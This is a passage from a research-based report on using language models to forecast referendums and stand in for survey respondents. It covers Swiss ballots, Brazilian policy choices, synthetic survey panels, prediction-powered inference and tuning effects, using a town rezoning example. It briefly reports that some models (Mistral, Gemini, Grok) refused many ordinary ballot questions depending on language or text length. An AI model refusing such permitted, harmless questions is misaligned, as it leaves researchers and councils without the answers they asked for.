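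Eight votes are far too few to show whether Llama's accuracy changed after the release date. Llama got 5 of the 8 right (62.5%), which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 91% for its true accuracy. That range is compatible with either a collapse or an improvement.

The eight votes took place in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. The government's recommendation won all of them, so a baseline that always predicts it gets eight right, compared with six for Command A and five for Llama. The check excludes GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models whose scores most need explaining, because they were released too recently for all eight votes to follow. GPT-5.4 disagreed with only one result in the full set, so it matched at least seven of these eight. If its training text ended before September 2025, it could not have memorized those seven results, but the baseline did at least as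 well.

### A left lean that disappeared on the ballot

Barmettler also gave the models a questionnaire on policies such as a national minimum wage. It came from Smartvote, a Swiss website that compares users' views with those of candidates. The analysis compared 66 models' answers to 67 questions with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All the models were clustered closely together to the left of the average member. Their answers generally agreed most with those of left-wing parties and least with those of the Swiss People's Party.

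On the real ballots, most models instead agreed most with the parties in the centre. On the questionnaire, the eight models in the main comparison had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre, but on the ballots they agreed with the Centre 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it leaned towards on the ballots, though with only eight models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

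Barmettler suggests that the questionnaire prompts models to agree with progressive principles, while a ballot presents a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that becomes warier of change will agree with them less, even if it has not moved to the right. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well.

For the models at the top of the table, memorised results could be a simpler explanation of the shift to the centre. Barmettler argues that they could not produce it, because knowing who won does not determine which party a model agrees with. But GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 results, so its agreement with any party is almost exactly the share of votes in which that party was on the winning side. Parties in the middle tend to win more often than parties at either end, so a model that only recited the results would appear centrist.

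Under either explanation, the questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model will answer on a specific proposal. Even if a council used a standard political test and found that a model leans clearly left, the council would not know whether to adjust a forecast about the factory site, or in which direction.

### The language of the question

Models could answer the same proposal differently in different languages. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, excluding refusals, and how often it answered Yes in each language.

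| | Same answer in all four | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral refused to answer 42% of the questions in Romansh. Counting those refusals as No would lower its Yes rate in Romansh to about 48%, still almost three times its rate in German. Qwen, Grok, DeepSeek and Command A each gave the same answer in all four languages on 77% to 83% of votes.

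French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently on European integration, welfare and the army, but Barmettler found no sign that asking a question in French brought out the views of French speakers. The gap between the models' French and German answers had no significant relationship with the gap between results in French-speaking and German-speaking cantons, although a test on 48 votes would detect a modest relationship only about half the time. Translating a prompt is therefore not a substitute for describing the people who speak the language.

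Barmettler also uses the language results as evidence against memorisation, since a model that remembers an outcome should give it in every language. This argument is reasonable for Mistral and Llama, but GPT-5.4 and Claude, which matched the actual outcomes best, were also the most consistent across languages, as we would expect if they had memorised those outcomes.

Language and text length also affected whether a model answered. Gemini refused nearly all the short German texts but only 13% when it received the full booklet. Grok refused more often with longer texts, including more than half of the French questions. The extra information rarely changed the answers the models did give. Each model gave the same answer at all three lengths on 81% to 96% of votes. Grok's answers shifted most, from 6% Yes with the summary to 25% with the full text, but only seven answers changed.

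### Choosing between proposals in Brazil

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) came closer to predicting what particular people want. They used a website from Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign that showed visitors two policies at a time, such as curbing tax evasion and privatising more state companies, and asked which they preferred. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, and 267 participants made 8,719 choices.

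The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) six language models on the choices of half the participants. They then gave the models each remaining participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, and asked which of two proposals that person had picked. Llama-2 was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Without fine-tuning, the models always chose whichever proposal came first.

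Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a baseline "bundle rule", which predicts that people choose the proposals of their own side's candidate. They made the comparison separately for each combination of voter and programme, and the models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants who picked something from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time.

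Some pairs came from the same candidate's programme, so the bundle rule could not predict which policy people would choose. The models were still right 65% to 77% of the time on these pairs, which is the most encouraging result for a town whose proposal has no party line. However, the models had learned from other people's choices among the same 67 policies, so they may have learned which policies were popular. The town has no similar record of choices about its factory site. A harder baseline would be a rule that always picks whichever policy won more often in the training half.

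All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. Both gaps remained after the researchers balanced the groups in the training data. The models' answers also depended on which proposal the prompt listed first. In some cases, a model chose the same proposal less than 70% of the time when the order changed.

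### Stretching a small sample

Gudiño and colleagues then asked whether predictions could make a small survey more useful. They gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. If w_ij is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j, the win rate of i is:

W_i = Σ_j w_ij ÷ Σ_j (w_ij + w_ji)

Win rates calculated from a random 5% of the 267 participants, or about 13 people, reproduced roughly 30% of the variation between proposals in the full group's win rates (R²). Fine-tuning a model on those 13 people and adding its predictions for about 50 others raised R² to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. The method helped mainly when the sample was below about 30% of participants.

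A gain that large is plausible because 13 people provide so little data. Together they made around 430 choices, so each of the 67 proposals appeared in only about 13 comparisons, and a few unusual choices could change its win rate a lot. The model smooths out some of this noise by treating similar proposals and similar people alike. The gain was even larger when the model had some of a participant's own choices as well as the demographic facts.

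R² measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the real results, but not how far off they are. If the real win rates of three proposals are 30%, 50% and 70%, and the predictions are 40%, 50% and 60%, R² is 100% even though two of the predictions are ten points off. Such errors matter little when a city wants to rank ideas. But a referendum's result depends on which side of 50% a proposal falls, so a ten-point error can easily reverse the prediction.

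Picking one of two policies is also different from voting for it. Someone who prefers apartments to a warehouse on the factory site may still vote against the apartments to keep the site as it is. The 267 participants were volunteers on a political website, so the study tested only whether a few of them could represent the rest of that group, which is a narrower question than whether they could represent Brazil's population.

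Researchers at ETH Zurich asked 180 people and two models which of 24 city projects they would support, such as closing a street to cars or holding a children's festival. ChatGPT almost always selected four or five projects, while the number people chose varied widely, according to Swissinfo's *AI would vote for mainstream parties, shows Swiss experiment*. The differences remained large even when the researchers asked the models to answer as a person would. The order of the list also influenced the models, and they chose cheaper projects more often than people did. A council that relied on the models could overestimate support for cheaper projects and underestimate how much residents disagree about how many to fund.

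### No published forward test

Nobody appears to have published a forward test on a referendum or ballot measure from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is a test on the British by-election in Makerfield in June 2026. On polling day, researchers asked six models to cast 42,265 simulated ballots, using personas built from census data. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* reports that four of the six predicted a Reform UK win. Labour's Andy Burnham won with 54.8% of the vote, and the personas had included no information about what local people thought of him.

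Swiss voters have decided eight more national proposals since Barmettler's study ended. The rule of predicting No to initiatives and Yes to Parliament's proposals was right on six of them. It was wrong on two in November 2026, when voters rejected the pension tax and, on the same day, approved an initiative to restrict fireworks. All the models in the study predate these votes, so anyone could test the same model versions on results that were not in their training data by giving them the new booklets with internet access off.

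Testing the models only on whether they pick the winning side would take years. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 75 referendums to distinguish a method that is right 85% of the time from a rule that is right 73% of the time, and Switzerland holds about ten a year. Asking the models to predict the percentage of Yes votes would give useful evidence much sooner, because researchers could then measure how far off each prediction was.

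## Synthetic and human answers to the same policy questions

Surveys allow a more detailed test than ballots. Researchers can give people and synthetic respondents the same questionnaire, often with dozens of questions, and compare their answers overall, by group and by individual. They can also ask about proposals too new to appear in a model's training text.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

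*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a report from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared high-quality polls with the answers of digital twins, which are personas each built from data about one particular person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

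One chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Other chapters examine topical questions and how the results change with the AI model used. Like Verasight, Pew has a stake in the result, because it makes its polls by interviewing people and the report says that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion.

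In the 2025 Verasight study by Morris that included the zoning question, the models' errors on Donald Trump's approval rating and on voting intentions for Congress ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, according to FlowingData, a website about statistics. With a range that wide, the choice of model can matter more than the prompt. Errors averaged about 8 points across the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives a higher average for the groups in the same study, more than 10 points.

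Later systems did better on the familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments that copied popular commercial methods. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on the congressional vote. It was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and more data and bigger models did not solve the problem.

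The synthetic answers may have matched Trump's approval closely because the model could draw on published polls, but a new proposal has no polls to draw on. A vendor that demonstrates its product on presidential approval is therefore using the case where buyers need it least. The town's rezoning is among the new and less prominent questions, where an error of 12.8 points would turn 47% support into almost 60%.

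Verasight could have chosen questions that it expected the models to fail, but for a later test it invited pollsters and market researchers to submit them. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put these questions to 2,000 American adults and to a matched synthetic sample. The synthetic answers failed to reproduce the human pattern on both political and non-political questions. The people who submitted the questions also work in the survey industry, but they had less control over the result than a company that writes its own test.

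### Policy opinions and unusual combinations of traits

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models on policy questions. It tested 18 models, from large commercial services to models small enough to run on a personal computer, against the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. The issues varied in prominence, level of support and partisan division.

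This variety made it possible to see that, on every issue, the models relied mainly on the persona's party. They beat random guessing, but a simple party-line rule would too. Shor and colleagues judged the errors too large for marketers or public officials to accept. They also did not see enough improvement across models to suggest that further development will solve the problem. The study dates from January 2026, so it does not show how models released since then would do.

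Shor and colleagues found that synthetic respondents were substantially less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, although companies often promote them as a way to reach people who rarely answer surveys. Suppose 30% of Republicans support a policy, but 55% of Black Republicans do. A model that predicts from party alone would estimate support among Black Republicans at 30%, which is 25 points too low. The group is too small for this error to show in the national total.

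Pollsters already estimate opinion in small groups with a statistical method called multilevel regression and poststratification. It estimates a group's opinion partly from the few members who took the survey and partly from similar people in larger groups, then weights the results by population. The method has weaknesses when a group has almost no respondents, but it uses some members' actual answers to the question, which a language model given only a persona does not have.

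Shor and colleagues also shuffled the order of the facts in the personas without rewording them. In some cases this moved estimated public support by ten points or more. Whether a council expects the rezoning to pass could therefore depend on whether it lists age before home ownership. Averaging over many random orders would make the forecast more stable, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Narrowing

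Synthetic answers usually vary less than human ones. If ten residents and ten synthetic respondents rated the rezoning from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), the synthetic ratings would usually be closer together.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Synthetic respondents | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

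The averages are identical, but three of the residents gave a rating of 2 or less, and they are the people most likely to come to the public meeting or hire a lawyer. The synthetic sample has no ratings that low, so if the council relied on it, it would expect a town that doesn't much care either way.

Synthetic answers can also narrow when the question has a fixed list of answers. A model that always returns the most likely answer turns a group's 70% support into 100%, and taking the majority of many runs has much the same effect. That would produce the near-universal answers in the Pew study. It would also remove rare answers. About 3% of people answered "don't know" to the questions on Trump and Congress in Morris's first study, but even the best model almost never did. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the model never chose some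 answers that people chose in the survey with questions from outside researchers.

Giving the model much more information about each person does not help much. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 experiments on digital twins built from each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The experiments covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own averaged only 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without any personal information. The researchers list several distortions, including stereotyping and too little difference between individuals.

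### Right totals from the wrong people

Even a synthetic sample with the right totals and amount of variation can consist of people unlike any real ones. Suppose the town asks 100 residents whether they want apartments on the factory site and whether they would accept a six-storey building.

| | Residents | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to apartments, yes to six storeys | 50 | 25 |
| Yes to apartments, no to six storeys | 0 | 25 |
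| No to apartments, yes to six storeys | 0 | 25 |
| No to apartments, no to six storeys | 50 | 25 |

Both columns show 50% support on each question. In the real town, nobody wants apartments in a lower building, but a quarter of the synthetic residents do, and a council relying on the synthetic sample might redesign the project for them.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for this problem. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point in space, and the distance between two points reflects how much two people's answers differ. For each real person, they find the nearest synthetic respondent and the nearest other real person. The measure, called the respondent coverage gap, is a ratio of these distances:

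coverage gap = distance to the nearest synthetic respondent ÷ distance to the nearest other person

Each distance is the 95th percentile across real people, so the measure reflects those who are hardest to match without depending on a single outlier. A second sample of real people would score about 1. A score of 1.27 means the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent is 27% greater than the distance to another real person.

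The test used the American part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 respondents). The researchers divided the respondents into overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, and had each model generate 100 synthetic respondents per group. They asked the model one question at a time and gave it up to three of the same synthetic respondent's earlier answers. "After correction" in the table means the researchers adjusted the synthetic answers to match the human totals on each question.

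| Coverage gap (1 is ideal) | World Values Survey | After correction | Election Studies | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
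| *Each answer drawn separately* | *1.16* | | *1.25* | |
| *Two types of person per group* | *1.11* | | *1.14* | |
| *Linked answers* | *1.04* | | *1.09* | |

The last three rows show ordinary statistical methods. The first draws each answer at random from the human totals for that question, ignoring the person's other answers, much like the synthetic column in the apartment example. Before correction, all six language models did worse than this method. The second assumes that each group contains two types of people who tend to answer differently. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

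This comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the test. A council with no survey data could not use any of these methods. The corrected columns are fairer, since they give the language models the human totals too. With that help, the language models did slightly better than drawing each answer separately, so they capture something about which opinions go together. They still did worse than the other two statistical methods, which were also fitted to how people's answers were related.

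The six models are mostly small and cheap. Switching to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, or using more reasoning, brought some scores near or below the simplest baseline, but no setting Kumagae and Kaneko tried beat the copula. The models also failed in different ways. On the World Values Survey, Llama's and Gemma's answers clustered around those of typical people and left unusual people without a match. On the Election Studies, Qwen and GPT-5.4 nano produced some respondents unlike any real person in the group.

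### Do models exaggerate group differences or shrink them?

The Pew study found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups, whereas Morris and colleagues found that synthetic answers pull each group towards an even split, which makes groups look more alike. In their tests, the error was 10.4 to 13.8 points for party groups, compared with 6.6 overall. The personas in Verasight's Senate forecast also understated the differences between groups.

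The form of the answer may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose 60% of group X and 40% of group Y support a proposal, and a model can roughly predict which way each group leans.

| | Group X | Group Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual support | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Each persona gives its likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Each persona gives a cautious probability | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

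With the same knowledge, a model exaggerates the difference between groups fivefold when it has to pick one answer and halves it when it gives a cautious probability. Two of the election tests fit this pattern. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Claude had to name one candidate, and it overstated the gap between men and women in all three elections. The Senate forecast used probabilities.

Including party in the persona could also either exaggerate or hide differences between groups. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support a policy, whatever their other traits. A group that is 80% Democratic then has 59% support, and one that is 40% Democratic has 47%, a difference of 12 points. If a model's answers instead put support at 95% among Democrats and 5% among Republicans, the figures become 77% and 41%, a difference of 36 points. But a model that relies on party will also give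 Black and white Republicans nearly the same answers, even if the two groups disagree.

Forcing a choice can change the difference in support between two groups when one has more undecided people. Suppose group X is 50% yes, 30% no and 20% don't know, and group Y is 30% yes, 20% no and 50% don't know. Support differs by 20 points overall, but by only 2.5 points among people with an opinion (62.5% in X and 60% in Y). A model that never answers "don't know" has to count undecided people as yes or no. If it counts those in X as yes and those in Y as no, the difference grows to 40 points.

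Shuffling the answer options can have the opposite effect. Researchers shuffle them to cancel out models' preference for the first option or the one labelled "A". Shor and colleagues cite an earlier test in which shuffling removed this preference but left the models choosing almost at random. Random choices between yes and no bring every group's share of yes answers close to 50%.

None of this can explain the whole disagreement, because in *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), a single method made differences between groups too large on some topics and too small on others. The study gave personas to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics including health, crime, employment and education. The models erased differences in people's reports of everyday experience, such as access to services, but exaggerated the divides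 by education, sex and race on other questions. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

One possible reason is that people write a great deal about how men and women, or graduates and non-graduates, disagree over politics, but much less about which of them has trouble getting a doctor's appointment. A model could then exaggerate the well-known divides and miss the others. Differences between the streets beside the factory site and other streets are probably among those less written about, since few people outside those streets have described the parking or light there.

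Ratto also compared the models with a simple baseline that gives every group the survey's overall average answer, and the models did worse. This can happen when the real differences between groups are small. If support is 45% in one group and 55% in another, a baseline of 50% is off by 5 points for each. A model that predicts 30% and 70% correctly identifies the more supportive group but is off by 15 points for each. The models' errors were larger for people with less education or lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

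The average is still a poor estimate for a group whose views really are different. In the town, average support is 47%, but support among people living beside the site is 20%. However, the average isn't presented as an estimate of the neighbours' views, whereas a synthetic sample gives the council a separate figure for them that looks like a finding.

### Predicting how support changes

A council that can still amend its plan may care less about the current level of support than about what would raise it, and a model can predict one well and the other badly. Suppose 47% of the town supports the original plan and 53% would support it with one floor fewer. A model that predicts 60% and 66% is 13 points too high both times, but it gets the six-point increase exactly right because the errors cancel. A model that predicts 47% for both versions is right about current support, but it would lead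 the council to drop an amendment that would win the vote.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that models can predict such effects. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with about 105,000 participants and 476 measured effects. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a text, for example with and without a certain argument, and compare the answers. GPT-4 simulated the answers to each version. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training text, the correlation was 0.90.

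That last figure makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. But GPT-4's predicted effects tended to be too large, which a correlation, like R², does not show. The 70 experiments also covered many subjects, which makes it easier to tell strong effects from weak ones. Accuracy was lower in very large studies that compared many ways of achieving the same goal, which is closer to a council's choice between five versions of one leaflet.

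The weak correlation of 0.20 in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* is compatible with this result. Hewitt and colleagues predicted average effects over a whole sample, where mistakes about individuals can cancel out, while the later study compared each twin's answers with those of its own human. Together, the two results suggest that a model may help rank arguments by their average effect but is a poor guide to which residents an argument will persuade.

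Pressetext's *KI-Personas torpedieren Meinungsumfragen* (October 2026) reports a more recent analysis from Syracuse University, which found that AI personas' opinions do not always change the way real voters' opinions do. If the personas' opinions change too little, a simulation will understate the effect of a good amendment, the opposite of GPT-4's error in the older study.

Sensitivity to the order of facts also complicates comparisons between two versions of a plan. If reordering the facts in a persona can move support by ten points, a six-point difference between the versions could come from the order alone. Anyone comparing them should therefore use the same personas, with the facts in the same order, for both versions, and then repeat the comparison with other orders to see whether the difference remains.

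### Correcting predictions with a small survey

Shor and colleagues suggest that combining language models with ordinary surveys may work better than replacing the surveys. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. A researcher gets a prediction for each of many people, interviews a small random sample of them, and uses their answers to measure how wrong the predictions are.

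Let f be the model's prediction for a person and y the person's real answer. With predictions for N people and interviews with n others from the same population, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

The first term is the mean prediction over the N people. The second is the mean of the human answer minus the model's prediction among the n people who took the survey. Suppose a model predicts an average of 55% support among 100,000 residents of a city, and the city surveys 300 others. The model predicted 54% support among those 300, but 46% are in favour. The gap is −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 8 = 47%.

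The correction removes a constant bias completely, even a very large one. What the predictions add is precision, and that depends on how well they distinguish supporters from opponents. A refined version of the method multiplies each f by a weight λ, so that the user can rely less on a weak model. If N is very large, nearly all the random error comes from the survey, and the variance of the estimate is:

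variance = (σ_y² − 2λrσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) ÷ n

Here σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions, and r is the correlation between them. The best weight is λ = rσ_y/σ_f, which reduces the variance to σ_y²(1 − r²)/n. An ordinary survey of m people has a variance of σ_y²/m. The two are equally precise when:

m = n ÷ (1 − r²)

With 300 interviews and a correlation of 0.5, m = 300 ÷ 0.75 = 400. The language model adds the equivalent of 100 interviews, and the margin of error falls from about 5.7 to 4.9 points. This gain is an upper limit, because in practice N is finite and the user has to estimate the best weight from the data.

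| Correlation between prediction and answer | 300 interviews are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 313 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 588 |
| 0.9 | 1,579 |

At a correlation of 0.20, the average for the digital twins, 100,000 synthetic respondents add as much precision as 13 more interviews. The weight matters as well. If predictions vary as much as real answers, the simple version without a weight is no more precise than the survey alone at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.2, it is less precise, and the 300 interviews give only as much precision as about 188 would without the model.

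The method also needs a random sample. If the 300 people are volunteers who feel strongly about the project, the measured gap will be wrong for everyone else. Correcting the total also does not correct the predictions for groups within it. In the first town example, the model overestimated total support by 1.2 points and support among residents beside the site by 30, so subtracting 1.2 points from every prediction leaves the prediction for those residents almost 29 points too high.

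To correct that figure, the council needs to know the gap between synthetic and human answers among the neighbours. If they are a tenth of the population, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. If the synthetic and human answers have a correlation of 0.5, combining them gives at most the precision of 40 interviews. The margin of error for the group would still be about 15 points, and the surest way to reduce it is to interview more neighbours.

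## Experiments on whose views the model projects

Suppose a forecast puts support among the factory site's neighbours at 50% when it is really 20%. If the model has little information about the neighbours, its forecast could reflect the majority's view, the model's own default position or the view of the company that developed it. Errors towards the majority's view mostly harm minorities, while errors towards the model's default position harm any group whose views differ from that default, even a majority. If the error comes from the developer's view, it should change when the council switches to another company's model.

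### A formula for the pull

Suppose a prediction mixes the group's real view with the model's default position:

prediction = (1 − w) × true support + w × default

The weight w runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (only projection). If true support is 40%, the default is 90% and w is 0.3, the prediction is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%, so the council expects to win a vote that it will lose by 20 points.

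The error equals w × (default − true support), so a model can be accurate about one group and badly wrong about another. With the same w and default, the model would estimate support exactly for a group with 90% support and overestimate it by 21 points for a group with 20%.

The next table uses w = 0.3 for the town, with a pull first towards its overall support of 47% and then towards a default of 90%.

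| | True support | Pulled towards the whole town | Pulled towards the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the site (100 voters) | 20% | 28.1% | 41% |
| Elsewhere (900 voters) | 50% | 49.1% | 62% |
| Whole town | 47% | 47% | 59.9% |

A pull towards the whole town leaves the total exactly right, but it puts the neighbours' support about 8 points too high and everyone else's about 1 point too low. In both cases the difference between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 21, so a researcher needs the predicted levels of support to tell the two apart. If a model predicts 41% and 62% for groups whose real support is 20% and 50%, then 1 − w is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7, and the default is (41 − 0.7 × 20) ÷ 0.3 = 90%. The researcher can compare that figure with the model's answer when it has no persona.

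Identifying the developer's influence requires another comparison, either between different companies' models or between versions of one model before and after the company trained it to behave in a certain way. The formula also can't distinguish a model that hedges every estimate towards 50% from one with a default of 50%, and it doesn't fit the exaggerated group differences in the Pew study at all.

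### False consensus

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 with 504 Stanford undergraduates, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic experiments for language models. In one of their stories, a professor lets students choose between writing a term paper alone and writing it in groups. Participants who preferred to work alone estimated that 67.4% of their peers would choose the same, while those who preferred groups estimated that 45.9% would choose to work alone. The effect is the gap between the two estimates, here 21.5 points.

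Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, repeated the experiment with four models and 40 student personas. They told each persona which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree.

| Gap in points | Term paper | Supermarket release form | Traffic ticket | Vote on space research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1977) | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
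| GPT-4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories, though usually a smaller one than people did. The researchers assigned the choices because nearly all of a model's personas made the same choice when allowed to choose freely. For example, all 40 GPT-4 personas wanted to write the term paper alone. The main experiment therefore shows that stating a view in the prompt can raise a model's estimate of how many people share it, but not that the model's own default position has the same effect. However, Choi and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in free choices where a model's personas had split between the options.

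A second experiment suggests that the estimates shift toward whichever side the prompt's arguments support. When the prompt included an argument against the persona's choice, the gap in the supermarket story turned negative for all four models, with Claude's falling from 25.5 to −29.5. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step cut its gap in the space vote from 20 points to 0.3, but asking it to review its reasoning as well raised its gap in the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5.

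Zhang, Shan and colleagues (*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, 2026) found the same sensitivity with newer methods. They had a language model predict one participant's attitude in each of 1,821 Reddit conversations about AI models as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). They then rewrote the last message from another participant. Adding favourable arguments raised the predicted attitude by about 0.45 on average, whereas a plain rewording barely changed it. Real people may also respond to new arguments, and the study did not test whether these participants would have. But a council that includes its own leaflet in the prompt could raise predicted support without learning anything about the residents.

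Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) compared models' default positions with their estimates of other people more directly in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time. Models that project their default positions onto other people would show this pattern, but so would models whose defaults are themselves guesses at the majority's view. Many of the statements were also uncontroversial, so agreeing and expecting others to agree was often correct. Separating these explanations requires questions on which most people reject the model's answer.

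### What tuning does to the answers

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to continue text from the internet and other sources, then tune it on example answers and human ratings so that it is helpful and avoids harm. Comparing base and tuned models shows how much of a default position comes from tuning.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is an early experiment of this kind. It gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 Pew survey questions and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A similarity score of 1 means that a model's answers are distributed exactly like the group's.

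| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, while those of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, so tuning did not bring it closer to liberals or high earners. Its distance from them grew less than its distance from other groups. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift.

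The tuned model's scores fell partly because it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which matches the most common view among Democrats but leaves out their disagreement. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Tuning may favour certain groups, and the model may then reduce each group to its majority view, which would be two separate kinds of projection.

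The people who rated answers for OpenAI were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this match doesn't prove that the raters' opinions influenced the models, because OpenAI's production systems used other data and raters that the company has not made public. Personas brought most models slightly closer to the groups described, but by similar amounts for every group, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

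*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using published versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, from successive stages of tuning. The test covered 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. Before tuning, the standard deviation of the model's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. After the first stage, it was 0.59 times the human figure, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Later stages restored very little of the variation.

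The most accurate version, which Ziaei trained further on answers to other questions in the same survey, got 57.9% of answers right. GPT-4o got 52.8%, about the same as the 52.6% from always giving the most common answer to each question. But the most accurate version kept half of the human variation overall and only 11% of it in Nigeria, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick a model that removed most of the disagreement among Nigerians.

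This is good evidence that tuning pulls answers towards the most common one among similar people. It is weaker evidence on whether a minority's answers move towards those of the majority of the whole population, as in the town example. The low accuracy for Black Republicans in the tests by Shor and colleagues fits a pull towards the answers of other Republicans, who are the majority in that group.

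In *SimBench* (2025), base models generally predicted survey answers more accurately than tuned models when people disagreed, and tuned models did better when people agreed. This suggests that the tuned chatbots councils can easily buy are less suitable than base models for predicting close ballots, where people disagree.

### Socially desirable answers

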